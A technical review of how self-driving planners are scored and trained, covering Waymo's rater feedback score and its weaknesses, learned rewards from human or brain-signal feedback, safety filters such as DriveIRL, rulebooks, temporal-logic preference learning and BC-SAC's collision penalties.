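The driverless-taxi company Waymo has published a collection of rated trajectories for difficult scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras. The scenes include roadworks, debris, animals, cyclists losing control and vehicles cutting in. Waymo used rules and a language model to search its driving logs for such events, and people then reviewed the results. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, about 0.03% of the driving passed both stages.

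The dataset has 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Waymo has released the ratings for the validation segments and keeps the test ratings hidden. Raters produce them as follows:

1. They watch the segment and choose the earliest moment when the critical event is visible.
2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible five-second trajectories from that moment, and software narrows them down to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
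3. The raters pick three, including at least one that they consider good driving.
4. They score each trajectory from 0 to 10. It starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or for inefficiency. If it has several faults at once, raters may deduct more at their discretion.

The best of the three always scores at least 6, the minimum for a trajectory to count as safe and feasible.

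Raters can see the map, the camera images and what the other road users went on to do. This helps them spot a collision, but it also gives them hindsight that the planner won't have. The recorded traffic also doesn't react to the trajectory they are rating. Each trajectory has only one score, so the dataset can't show how much raters would disagree.

By these rules, if a car comes up behind a slower one, hanging back might lose 1 point for inefficiency and score 9. Following too closely would lose 2 for safety and score 8. Braking late could lose 2 for safety, 2 for reaction time and 1 for sudden braking, and score 5. This ranking is reasonable, but a safety fault loses only as many points as two cases of needless delay. The standard deductions also don't distinguish a short gap from a collision, so any difference in score depends on the rater's discretion.

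### The rater feedback score

Waymo uses these ratings to score a planner's own trajectory, which will rarely match any of the three exactly. The rater feedback score compares positions at 3 and 5 seconds. Around each rated trajectory is a rectangle, the trust region, in which the planner gets that trajectory's full score *s*. Outside it, the score decays with distance:

$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max\{\max(\Delta_{\text{lng}}/\tau_{\text{lng}},\; \Delta_{\text{lat}}/\tau_{\text{lat}})\,-\,1,\;0\}}$$

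Δ is the planner's distance from the rated position, measured along the road (lng) and sideways (lat), and τ is the distance allowed. At an initial speed of 11 m/s or more, τ is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. It shrinks at lower initial speeds, reaching half these values below 1.4 m/s. The planner's score is the highest of the three results at each time, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

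Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the planner hangs back even more than A does. It is 5 metres behind A's position at 3 seconds and 9 metres behind at 5 seconds. Both distances are 1.25 times the limit, so the score is

$$9 \times 0.1^{0.25} \approx 5.06$$

B and C are further ahead and give lower results. A planner that copies B would score 8, so here extra caution is penalized more than tailgating.

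This exponential decay depends on distance from a rated trajectory, whether the planner is in more or less danger there, although *FROST-Drive* (2026) cites the decay as the reason the score is strongly focused on safety. A plan can also cause a collision while staying inside a trust region. At 5 m/s, the region extends about 1.24 metres to each side at 5 seconds. If a trajectory with a score of 10 passes 1 metre from a cyclist, a plan that is 1.1 metres closer hits the cyclist and can still score 10.

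The floor hides the worst outcomes. A plan that matches a trajectory rated 0 for a crash gets 4, and so does a harmless plan that is far from all three rated trajectories. Suppose a planner can't tell in advance whether a brisk trajectory will earn 10 or end in a crash and earn 4, while a slower one will certainly earn 9. With a crash probability of *q*, the two are equally good when

$$10\,(1 - q) + 4q = 9$$

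so *q* is 1/6. Used as a reward, the score would accept almost a one-in-six chance of a crash to avoid one point's worth of delay. The junction reward that Knox and colleagues examined had nearly the same threshold.

Xu and colleagues at Waymo designed the rater feedback score to compare models on recorded scenes, where human ratings have advantages over automatic scores. An automatic collision check needs the position and future path of every object, which are difficult to determine for a flock of birds. Automatic scores may also penalise a car for leaving the road when that is the right way to avoid an emergency. Across 19 submissions, the rater feedback score correlated only mildly with closeness to the recorded drive, so it measures something other than imitation, though not necessarily safety.

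### Training on the score

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used the score as a training reward. Poutine is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that first learned to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's difficult scenes. It then generated eight trajectories for each of the 479 rated validation scenes, and reinforcement learning made the trajectories with above-average scores more likely. This raised its score on the hidden test from 7.91 to 7.99, the highest in Waymo's 2025 challenge.

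On the validation scenes, the model already scored 8.12 before this second stage, and the recorded drives scored 8.13. A higher score could come from fewer dangerous plans, less needless braking or a closer match with the positions that raters happened to choose. The floor also limits what the model can learn. If all eight trajectories score 4, none is above average, so the model doesn't learn which to prefer, even if one hits a pedestrian and another stops safely.

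Scores have risen only a little since. In October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135 on the hidden test, compared with 8.079 for the best earlier published method. Their system adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning affects its trajectory. In November, *SWIFT* (2026) reached 8.005 and *NativeDrive* (2026) reached 7.86.

The best system is about 0.15 points ahead of Poutine. A planner could gain about that much by raising its score from 4 to 10 in one scene out of 40, or by avoiding needless braking that lowers its score by one point in one scene out of seven. These would be very different improvements in safety. Seo and Joa also tested the same driving model, with a separately trained controller, in a simulator where the car's actions change what happens next. It had 7 at-fault collisions in 300 ten-second drives, compared with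 13 without the controller. Even 7 is a very high crash rate for a model near the top of the ranking.

### Asking about danger more directly

Engineers can make up for the shortage of crashes by simulating near-crashes. They might show raters a car passing a cyclist at distances from 2 metres down to 20 centimetres, with different delays. If half of 1,000 pairs contain a near-crash, there are 500 useful answers instead of almost none. Showing so many doesn't in itself bias the fit, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts the answer to a given pair, not how often such pairs occur. Engineers can use the answers to estimate how much delay people would accept for another half metre of space, but extending that estimate to an actual collision would be guesswork.

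It also helps to ask raters which trajectory is safer and, as a separate question, which they would rather ride in. Otherwise, an impatient rater's dislike of delay can offset a danger they noticed. Waymo's raters already consider safety and efficiency separately, but the total score combines them at a fixed ratio of two to one. With separate scores, engineers could change that ratio or use the safety answers to rule out trajectories.

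Using three independent raters instead of one reduces random error by about 42%. A majority vote can still be wrong, because the one rater who calls a clip dangerous may be the only one who saw the child between the parked cars. Discussing large differences before averaging, as in the study of takeovers, lets that rater point out the child.

Raters can also be calibrated on clips with known outcomes.

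Engineers stop each clip before the outcome and mix in similar clips where nothing happens, so that they can count false alarms as well as hits. Suppose a rater flags 32% of the clips that lead to an event, the rate Xiang and colleagues found, and 10% of the others. If one clip in 100 leads to an event, only about 3% of the flagged clips do. Such ratings can help engineers choose clips for closer inspection, but engineers should not read them as probabilities. When a clip has no real outcome, engineers can calculate one, as Betschinske and Peters did, but the result depends on their assumption that the driver would not have slowed down.

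### Safety inferred from crowds and brain signals

Two methods from 2026 try to learn about safety without asking about it. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, start from the idea that people want different things but share a dislike of danger. In their model, each person's reward is a personal part plus a shared penalty of −*K* for anything unsafe. If clips have *L* steps and the personal part is never larger than *M* per step in either direction, then

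$$K > 2LM$$

guarantees that everyone prefers every safe clip to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward fitted to unlimited answers from such a crowd will also rank every safe clip above every unsafe one.

The learned reward again ranks behaviours without measuring how much better one is than another. Adding it to the reward for a new task gave results that depended heavily on the weight between the two. The results were also worse when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, because the learned reward then favoured that group's goals. The paper's alternative, which avoids choosing a weight, learns a set of behaviours that different kinds of users would approve of, and a second policy combines only those behaviours to do the new task.

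The table gives averages over six simulated robot tasks. A task reward of 1 matches a method given the true safety rule, and a safety cost of 1 matches a policy that ignores safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Adding the crowd's reward at equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combining approved behaviours (two versions) | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
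| Adding a reward from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The safety-only comparisons did best, which supports asking about safety separately. But Lin and Brown computed the answers from known rewards instead of asking people. They drew clips from both safe policies and policies trained to ignore safety, so there were many unsafe examples. When they flipped some answers at random, safety got worse. Real raters miss hazards, and one of Bıyık and Sadigh's participants preferred crashing to leaving the road, so the assumption that everyone ranks safe clips first is doubtful for driving.

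*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used brain activity instead of answers. Zhuang and colleagues recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 20 people driving in virtual reality, where a car ahead sometimes braked without warning. A surprising event typically produces a peak in the signal 300 to 500 milliseconds later. They trained a small network to predict from images of the scene whether the peak would be strong. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. They penalised a simulated car for getting into situations where the network predicted a strong peak.

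The table compares this with a reward trained on 2,000 comparisons that three people made between two-second clips. It gives average driving scores out of 100.

| Reward used in training | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| No human feedback | 16 | 45 |
| Human comparisons | 66 | 49 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

The brain signal did better in both scenarios, but the results varied a lot between the five training runs. In emergency braking, the standard deviations were 39 points for human comparisons and 31 for the brain signal, so the 13-point difference is weak evidence that the brain signal is better. The network also works only for the scenario it was trained on.

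It is also unclear how well the signal measures danger. The peak was much stronger when participants had to brake themselves than when an automated system braked for them, although the car ahead behaved the same way. Effort and surprise could explain the difference. Other bodily signals have similar problems. In the simulator study by He and colleagues, people's pupils tended to widen about 0.4 seconds before their reported risk rose, but neither the largest pupil response nor the highest heart rate was significantly related to peak risk across the nine events. Such signals may indicate when someone notices a hazard better than they indicate how serious it is.

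Zhuang and colleagues added a hand-set penalty of 100 for every collision to their reward, rather than relying on the brain signal to penalize crashes.

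## Placing a learned driving style beneath fixed safety rules

However large the collision penalty, a planner can still accept a collision if it saves enough time. A safety filter prevents this by removing the trajectories that a fixed check finds unsafe. The planner then chooses the remaining trajectory with the highest learned reward, so nobody has to decide how much saved time would justify a crash.

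The filter does not change the relative probabilities of the remaining trajectories. In the running example, with every weight at 1, removing late braking (C) raises the probability of hanging back (A) from 0.245 to 0.269 and that of following closely (B) from 0.665 to 0.731. The odds of A against B stay at about 0.37 because they depend only on the costs of A and B. Close following still passes the filter. Engineers could tighten the check until B fails too, but then they would be setting the following gap by hand.

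### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

Motional tried this arrangement on public roads before it built TreeIRL. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner for following a lane in dense traffic. In each cycle, it generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, each with a constant acceleration between braking at 5 m/s² and speeding up at 1.5 m/s².

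The filter then tests whether the car could follow each candidate for one second and still brake safely. It assumes that the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² after that second, and that all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s² from the start. A candidate passes if the distance to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 metres. If both cars are travelling at speed *v* and the candidate holds that speed, the gap *d* in metres must satisfy

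$$d \;\ge\; 1.5 + v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 2.5} - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 3.5}$$

At 10 m/s this distance is 17.2 metres. The filter also makes the braking build up gradually, which adds about 3.5 metres, so the car needs a gap of about 2.1 seconds. At other speeds the minimum gap is at least about 1.9 seconds. The expert drivers had gaps of less than 1.7 seconds in 6.2% of the recorded scenarios. The filter makes a car with so short a gap slow down, so it limits close following as well as late braking.

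A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the candidates that pass, using six hand-chosen kinds of feature. Motional trained it by maximum-entropy IRL on three fifths of the 182,032 scenarios cut from 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. Motional had removed the scenarios with lane changes.

Phan-Minh and colleagues removed one kind of feature at a time, retrained the network, and tested it on 1,000 simulated ten-second scenarios. They defined tailgating as coming within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.

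| Feature removed | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| Time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
| Distance and speed relative to the vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 |
| Maximum jerk | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.825 |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.821 |
| Consistency with the car's recent motion | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |
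| Speed limit | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.809 |

A rate of 0.001 corresponds to one collision, so differences between one and five collisions could easily be due to chance. The 55 collisions that occurred when time to collision was left out are too many for chance to explain.

The filter can also affect what the network learns. Like Rosbach and colleagues, Motional represents each recorded drive by the nearest candidate, but it first removes candidates that might be unsafe. When Phan-Minh and colleagues skipped that step, the collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036 and the tailgating rate from 0.015 to 0.049. In the running example, if the driver followed closely and B fails the check, the network learns from the nearest candidate that passes, which may be A. This corrects a bad habit without discarding the scene, but the network then partly learns the engineers' safety standard rather than the drivers'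 preferences.

The final test used 3,000 other scenarios.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Progress score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with the filter | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.971 | 0.815 |
| DriveIRL without the filter | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.986 | 0.830 |
| Standard car-following rules | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.987 | 0.898 |
| Constant speed | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.902 | 0.992 |

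The first two collision rates correspond to about three and nine collisions, which is weak evidence for the filter. The drop in tailgating, from about 51 scenarios to 18, is stronger evidence. The filter also slightly reduced progress and comfort.

The other vehicles in these tests replayed their recorded movements without reacting, so Phan-Minh and colleagues counted only collisions with vehicles in front. This is reasonable, but a filter is likely to cause needless braking, and these tests can't show whether that braking leads to rear-end crashes.

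On the Strip, DriveIRL drove 8.8 of 11 miles autonomously without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it, about 80% each time. Most takeovers were compulsory, because the planner was not meant to handle situations such as construction zones and bus stops. The operator also took over for undesired behaviour twice without the filter and never with it. But even if the filter made no difference to how often such behaviour occurred, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing none in 6.9 miles. In one published clip, the operator takes over after the planner fails to handle a sharp cut-in. The trials show that a planner using a learned score can follow a lane in heavy traffic, but they are far too short to establish how safe it is.

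### Calibrating a planner that already avoids collisions

Engineers can also start from a planner that has its own collision avoidance and learn only its adjustable parameters. Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2019) took this approach at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in *Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning*. Their planner is designed to keep to the lane centre and a target speed, limit acceleration and leave a safe distance. They estimated how far each of four drivers tolerated departures from these aims, using half an hour of simulated driving per person.

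The resulting planners differed as their drivers did. At 50 km/h, the most cautious planner started responding to a vehicle about 111 metres ahead, and the one trained on a professional test driver at about 59 metres. Three of the four drivers exceeded the target speed on the straights, but their planners almost never did. The planners stayed below the target because driving slower made their other aims easier to meet, not because of a hard limit. With different aims, they might have copied the drivers' speeding.

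### Strict priority among rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) ranks trajectories, whereas a filter divides them into allowed and forbidden. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with zero meaning full compliance, and some rules have priority over others. Trajectory *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *y* violates more than *x* does.

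Under a weighted sum, enough saved time can make up for any violation. Strict priority prevents this. If the rule on following gaps ranks above the rule on delay, a plan that keeps the full gap beats one that falls a centimetre short, even if keeping the gap adds ten minutes. Because strict priority handles everyday trade-offs poorly, *Rulebooks* also lets engineers give several rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum. A learned cost fits naturally into such a group at the bottom of the ranking. The following gap could appear twice, with the public minimum near the top and personal preference near the bottom.

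*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) softens strict priority differently. At each level, the method passes down every candidate that is about as good as the best one. This keeps tiny differences in a noisy measurement from deciding the choice, but a candidate rejected at one level can't return by doing well at a lower one.

Censi and colleagues used rulebooks of about 15 rules in the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. The company estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Engineers can use local driving data to learn lower-ranked rules, or numbers such as the clearance to leave around an obstacle. Censi and colleagues say this never compromises safety, even if the data are malicious, but that is true only for the aspects of safety that the top rules cover. If those rules only forbid contact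 with a cyclist, and the car learns its clearance from drivers who pass too close, it will also pass too close.

The order of the rules can also affect who gets hurt. In one nuTonomy test, two vehicles, one in the car's own lane and one oncoming, suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. When the rules treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When the rules prioritised avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation should set these priorities. Neither driving data nor an engineer's judgement seems a good substitute.

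A later extension, *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), covers trajectories with uncertain outcomes. It also points out that a rulebook can leave two rules unranked, such as rules against two kinds of harm that nobody has agreed how to compare. A weighted sum requires a numerical trade-off between them.

### Preferences that cannot reverse a rule

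The methods so far apply the rules when the planner chooses a trajectory, but Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) build them into the learning in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*. They write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. For each rule, a trajectory gets a score that is positive if the trajectory obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it, and the size of the score shows by how much.

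Suppose a car near a pedestrian must stay behind the crossing and below a speed limit. For each trajectory, the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins:

$$r = \min(w_1 m_1,\; w_2 m_2)$$

One trajectory stops 2 metres short of the crossing and stays 1 m/s below the speed limit. Another stops 1 metre short and stays 3 m/s below the limit. Each trajectory's score is the smaller of its two margins after weighting. With weights of 1 on distance and 3 on speed, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1. With weights of 3 and 1, the first scores 1 and the second scores 3. Weights learned from people's answers can therefore determine which of the two ranks higher. A third trajectory stops 5 metres short but exceeds the limit by 0.1 m/s. Its score is negative under any positive weights, so it always ranks below the other two.

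If a passenger prefers an illegal rolling stop, no weights can reproduce that answer either, so the method fits as many of the other answers as it can.

Eight people each compared 50 pairs of rule-abiding trajectories at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. On held-out pairs, the method correctly predicted 77.0% of answers at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, compared with 75.7% and 88.4% for a Bradley-Terry model, so the safety guarantee did not reduce accuracy.

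Karagulle and colleagues then tested models fitted to one participant's answers on pairs of stop-sign trajectories, one rule-abiding and one in violation. Their method preferred the rule-abiding trajectory every time, which its construction guarantees. The Bradley-Terry model did so in 40% of pairs and a standard classifier in 31%, both below chance. These two models had trained only on rule-abiding trajectories. After also training on 50 pairs that included a violation, they reached 87% and 100%. Examples of violations can therefore solve much of the problem, but they don't guarantee that the models will reject other kinds of violation.

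*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) extends the method to rankings and demonstrations, and reformulates the fitting problem so that standard optimisation software can solve it. Neither version protects people whom the written rule leaves out. For example, a car that stops at a stop sign and then drives into a cyclist still satisfies a rule that requires only a full stop before the sign.

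### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Several recent planners add a check to a large neural network, which is harder to inspect than a weighted sum. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, leave the network unchanged and adjust its trajectory from several starting points to produce candidates. They reject any candidate that would come within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position over the next three seconds. The car then follows the remaining candidate that scores best under hand-set weights.

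On 220 simulated routes, the complete system reduced collisions from 117 to 97, although the car also drove further. To isolate the effect of checking predicted positions, Hu and colleagues removed the check on 36 of the routes. The car had 17 collisions without it and 10 with it, over almost the same distance. Even with the check, the car collided about once every 300 metres. The routes are full of deliberately difficult situations, but the result shows that a check of predicted positions can miss many collisions.

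Other designs combine a complete learned planner with a complete rule-based one. Mosaic, by Le Large and colleagues, verifies and scores trajectories from both, and has fallback manoeuvres. *SAH-Drive* (2025) switches between them according to their scores and the type of scene.

Companies describe similar arrangements but do not publish figures for how much the checks help. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, treats rules such as stopping at red lights as fixed and learns the rest from expert drivers. Aurora's *AI Alignment* explains that the company's software proposes a broad set of behaviours and then ranks them. Torc, another truck developer, adds rule-based guardrails to a driving system trained by reinforcement learning.

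Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer that verifies the trajectories its main model generates. Better models aren't enough because even the best ones hallucinate, the company's head of onboard software said, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). But Waymo (2026) describes the verification layer as itself AI-based. A learned check may recognise dangers that no short rule covers, but it needs separate evidence that it works, and it could miss the same dangers as the main model if the two trained on similar data.

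### Wrong predictions and empty lists

A filter checks a planned trajectory against predictions of what other road users will do. Hu and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction can make their check meaningless. They check against only the most likely movement of each road user, but no candidate trajectory passed in 11.2% of planning steps on their development data. When they required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the figure rose to 22.6%, so they kept the weaker check. Their car also has a forward radar that limits its speed and can trigger emergency braking without using the predictions.

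A filter can also reject the only trajectory that would avoid a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 5 m/s cuts in 8 metres ahead of one travelling at 10 m/s, and that brakes act instantly. Under DriveIRL's assumptions, the car in front stops after another 3.6 metres. Constant braking at 5 m/s² would stop the following car in 10 metres, leaving a gap of 1.6 metres. But the filter calculates the stopping distance as if the following car eased off to 2.5 m/s² after one second, which gives 12.5 metres. Only 11.6 metres are available, so even the hardest braking candidate is rejected.

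The planner therefore needs a rule for an empty list. Hu and colleagues make the car follow the centre of its route at its current speed, subject to the radar limit. Rulebooks never produce an empty list, because they always rank one trajectory as least bad. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tries to prevent an empty list by always keeping a second trajectory in reserve, with controlled braking as the fallback. If the reserve trajectory is safe for every position the other car could reach, the planner can still use the rest of it at the next step. This works as long as the other driver stays within the predicted range, but a sharp cut-in may fall outside it.

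### Scores that depend on the filter

Training with a filter can leave the learned part unable to drive safely without it. In the running example, a filter that removes C before the fit leaves only A and B, and the gap weight eventually turns negative. The planner would then favor shorter gaps, down to the filter's limit. One remedy is to keep unsafe candidates in the fit as alternatives the driver rejected, but never use one to represent the recorded drive. DriveIRL's low collision rate without its filter suggests that its network did not depend much on the filter.

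Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. In Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, the learner controls a small drone, and the filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A controller that trained without the filter may keep attempting forbidden actions and getting corrected, which makes the motion jerky. A controller that trained with it flew more smoothly but may come to rely on the corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues discourage this by subtracting a penalty for each correction:

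$$R' = R - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

Here *u* is the action and α sets the strength of the penalty.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained to its optimum under a perfect filter, and used with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best possible safe policy. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would leave the set of situations from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. Nobody can compute that set for a busy road, because it depends on what every other driver might do. In practice, engineers should use the same filter in training and on the road so that the policy learns to avoid overrides, as *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also does for robots. If they change the filter, they should retrain or at least retest the policy.

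### Rules that forbid a sensible exception

Suppose a filter forbids both crossing a double line and hitting an obstacle, and the car can't stop in time. The car must either hit the obstacle or swerve across the line, so the filter rejects every option, even if the opposite lane is clear. Censi and colleagues show that a rulebook can let the car cross by ranking collision avoidance above lane markings. But somebody has to foresee the conflict and rank the rules. Even a rule as simple as stopping at red lights needs an exception for when a police officer waves traffic through.

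How a rule measures violations also matters. Censi and colleagues advise against a speed rule that records only whether the car exceeded the limit. Once something more important forces the car to speed, such a rule gives it no reason to slow down again. A rule that counts the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed, still gives the car a reason to slow down.

### What to log and test

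For every planning step, engineers should log which candidates the filter removed, which rule removed each one, how many were left, and which candidate the learned cost ranked first before filtering. They should also log the assumptions the filter used about other road users, so they can later compare them with what those people did.

The most useful measure is probably how often the filter removes the learned cost's first choice. If that share rises from 1% to 5% after retraining, the learned part has become more dependent on the filter, even if the collision rate hasn't changed. The share of steps where the filter leaves no candidate matters as much, and should be reported by type of scene because a low average can hide a filter that leaves none at most sharp cut-ins.

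Engineers should run the planner in simulation with and without the filter, as Motional did, but with traffic that reacts to the car, so that they can also count rear-end collisions. They should make other vehicles brake harder and cut in closer than the filter assumes, and include scenes where the right response breaks a lower-ranked rule. They should also test each threshold at several values. If they increase the minimum gap slightly and the car then follows at exactly the new gap, the filter is setting the driving style and the learned weight has little effect.

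To be 95% confident that undesired takeovers happen less than once per 1,000 miles, a company would need to drive about 3,000 test miles without one, far more than the DriveIRL trials covered. It would have to start again after any change to the filter or the learned cost that could affect the result.

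## Adding collision penalties to imitation of human drivers

A safety filter removes dangerous trajectories while the car is driving, but it doesn't improve the policy that proposes them. Engineers can improve the policy during training by having it imitate human drivers and penalising it for collisions in simulation. The policy learns driving style and conventions from the human recordings, and a short hand-written reward teaches it to avoid crashes, which the recordings hardly contain.

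### Why copying is weakest near a crash

Imitation learning minimises the average difference from human driving, so rare scenes have little effect on what the policy learns. If one scene in 1,000 is dangerous and the policy's error there is ten times its usual error, those scenes raise its average error by only 0.9%. Recordings of human driving also contain few recoveries from mistakes.

The usual measures of error also ignore the direction of a mistake. Suppose a human brakes hard behind a stopping car. A plan that ends 2 metres further forward may hit that car, while one that ends 2 metres further back is safe. As *DriveDPO* points out, a squared-error loss penalises both equally.

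Near a crash, the right action can also change abruptly. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, describe a car turning left across the path of an oncoming one. If the oncoming car slows down, the turn is safe, but if it is slightly faster, the turning car has to wait. A network that has learned to respond smoothly to changes in speed may do something in between, such as stopping halfway across. They instead trained separate policies to imitate aggressive and timid driving, and used RL with a very large collision penalty to learn when to switch between them.

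### Expected reward plus the likelihood of human actions

The more common approach trains a single policy π on both goals at once:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\ln \pi(a|s)\big]$$

The first term is the discounted reward the policy collects when it drives in simulation. The second is the average log-probability the policy gives to the human's action in the recorded situations *D*. λ sets the weight given to imitation.

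The imitation term and the penalty matter in different states. In ordinary traffic, recorded actions are plentiful and a reward that only penalises danger is zero for almost any sensible action, so imitation determines what the car does. Once the car has drifted to within 40 centimetres of a lorry, there may be no recorded action to copy, and the reward determines what it does. Imitation still has some effect in unrecorded states, because training a neural network on recorded states also changes its behaviour in similar ones. The policy also has to reach a dangerous state in simulation before it can learn from the reward there.

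### Waymo's BC-SAC

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) applied this objective to more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco. Its method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, with an RL algorithm called soft actor-critic. In soft actor-critic, one network (the critic) estimates the future reward of each action, and another (the actor) learns to choose actions with high estimates. BC-SAC adds the imitation term to the actor's objective.

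The researchers cut the driving into 10-second scenes and used 6.4 million of them for training. To find the difficult ones, they trained a classifier on about 86,000 scenes that people had labelled. It predicts whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss if it drove the scene in simulation. They ranked a separate set of 4 million scenes by this prediction and took the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%.

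The reward has two parts. The first depends on the distance *d* in metres to the nearest other vehicle:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\; 0)$$

The 1 is an offset that makes the penalty start a metre before contact. If the car passes a parked lorry with a gap of 0.4 metres, the reward is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for each time step at that distance. The reward is zero at a metre or more and −1 at contact.

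The second part depends on the distance *e* to the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road:

$$R_{\text{off-road}} = \text{clip}(-1 - e,\; -2,\; 0)$$

Clipping keeps the result between −2 and 0. A car on the road 0.4 metres from the edge gets −0.6, a car at the edge gets −1, and a car a metre or more past the edge gets −2.

Taken literally, these formulas penalise being one metre off the road twice as much per time step as touching another vehicle at any speed. A car that swerves onto an empty verge to avoid a crash would lose reward by doing so. This problem matters less when the policy can avoid both, as it usually can.

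Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with behaviour cloning, with RL alone, and with MGAIL, a stronger imitation method that practises in the simulator. They counted a scene as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. Three of the four methods did best on the hard scenes after training on the hardest 10%. The exception was RL alone, which did slightly better after training on the hardest 1%. Training on the hardest 10% gave these average failure rates over three runs:

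| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

Progress is the distance driven along the route as a share of the human's distance. The "all" column uses a different set of scenes, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

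On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL. Across all scenes it failed slightly more often, though that difference is within the variation between training runs. This fits the idea that the reward matters most where examples are scarce. But the choice of training scenes mattered about as much as the reward. MGAIL failed in 7.28% of the hardest scenes when trained on all scenes, and training it on only the hardest tenth cut those failures by 42%.

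BC-SAC also drove a shorter distance than MGAIL, so it had fewer chances to fail. If failures are proportional to distance and BC-SAC's progress on the hardest scenes matched its overall progress, its failure rate per mile was still about 32% below MGAIL's. The shorter distance therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gain, although the gain's exact size is uncertain with only three runs of each method.

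### What counted as a failure

The other vehicles in Waymo's simulator replayed their recorded movements, so a car behind could run into BC-SAC if it slowed down where the human hadn't. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause:

| Cause | BC-SAC | MGAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clips an object with its side | 8 | 16 |
| Drives into another vehicle | 7 | 8 |
| Leaves the road | 2 | 8 |
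| Enters the wrong lane or merges badly | 7 | 0 |
| Runs a red light and collides | 1 | 2 |
| Is hit after departing from the recording | 15 | 6 |

Without the last row, the gap between the methods would be wider than 38%, although real drivers might not have avoided all of those collisions. The wrong lanes are more worrying because the reward has no term for lanes, and the policy seems to sometimes leave the correct lane to gain clearance.

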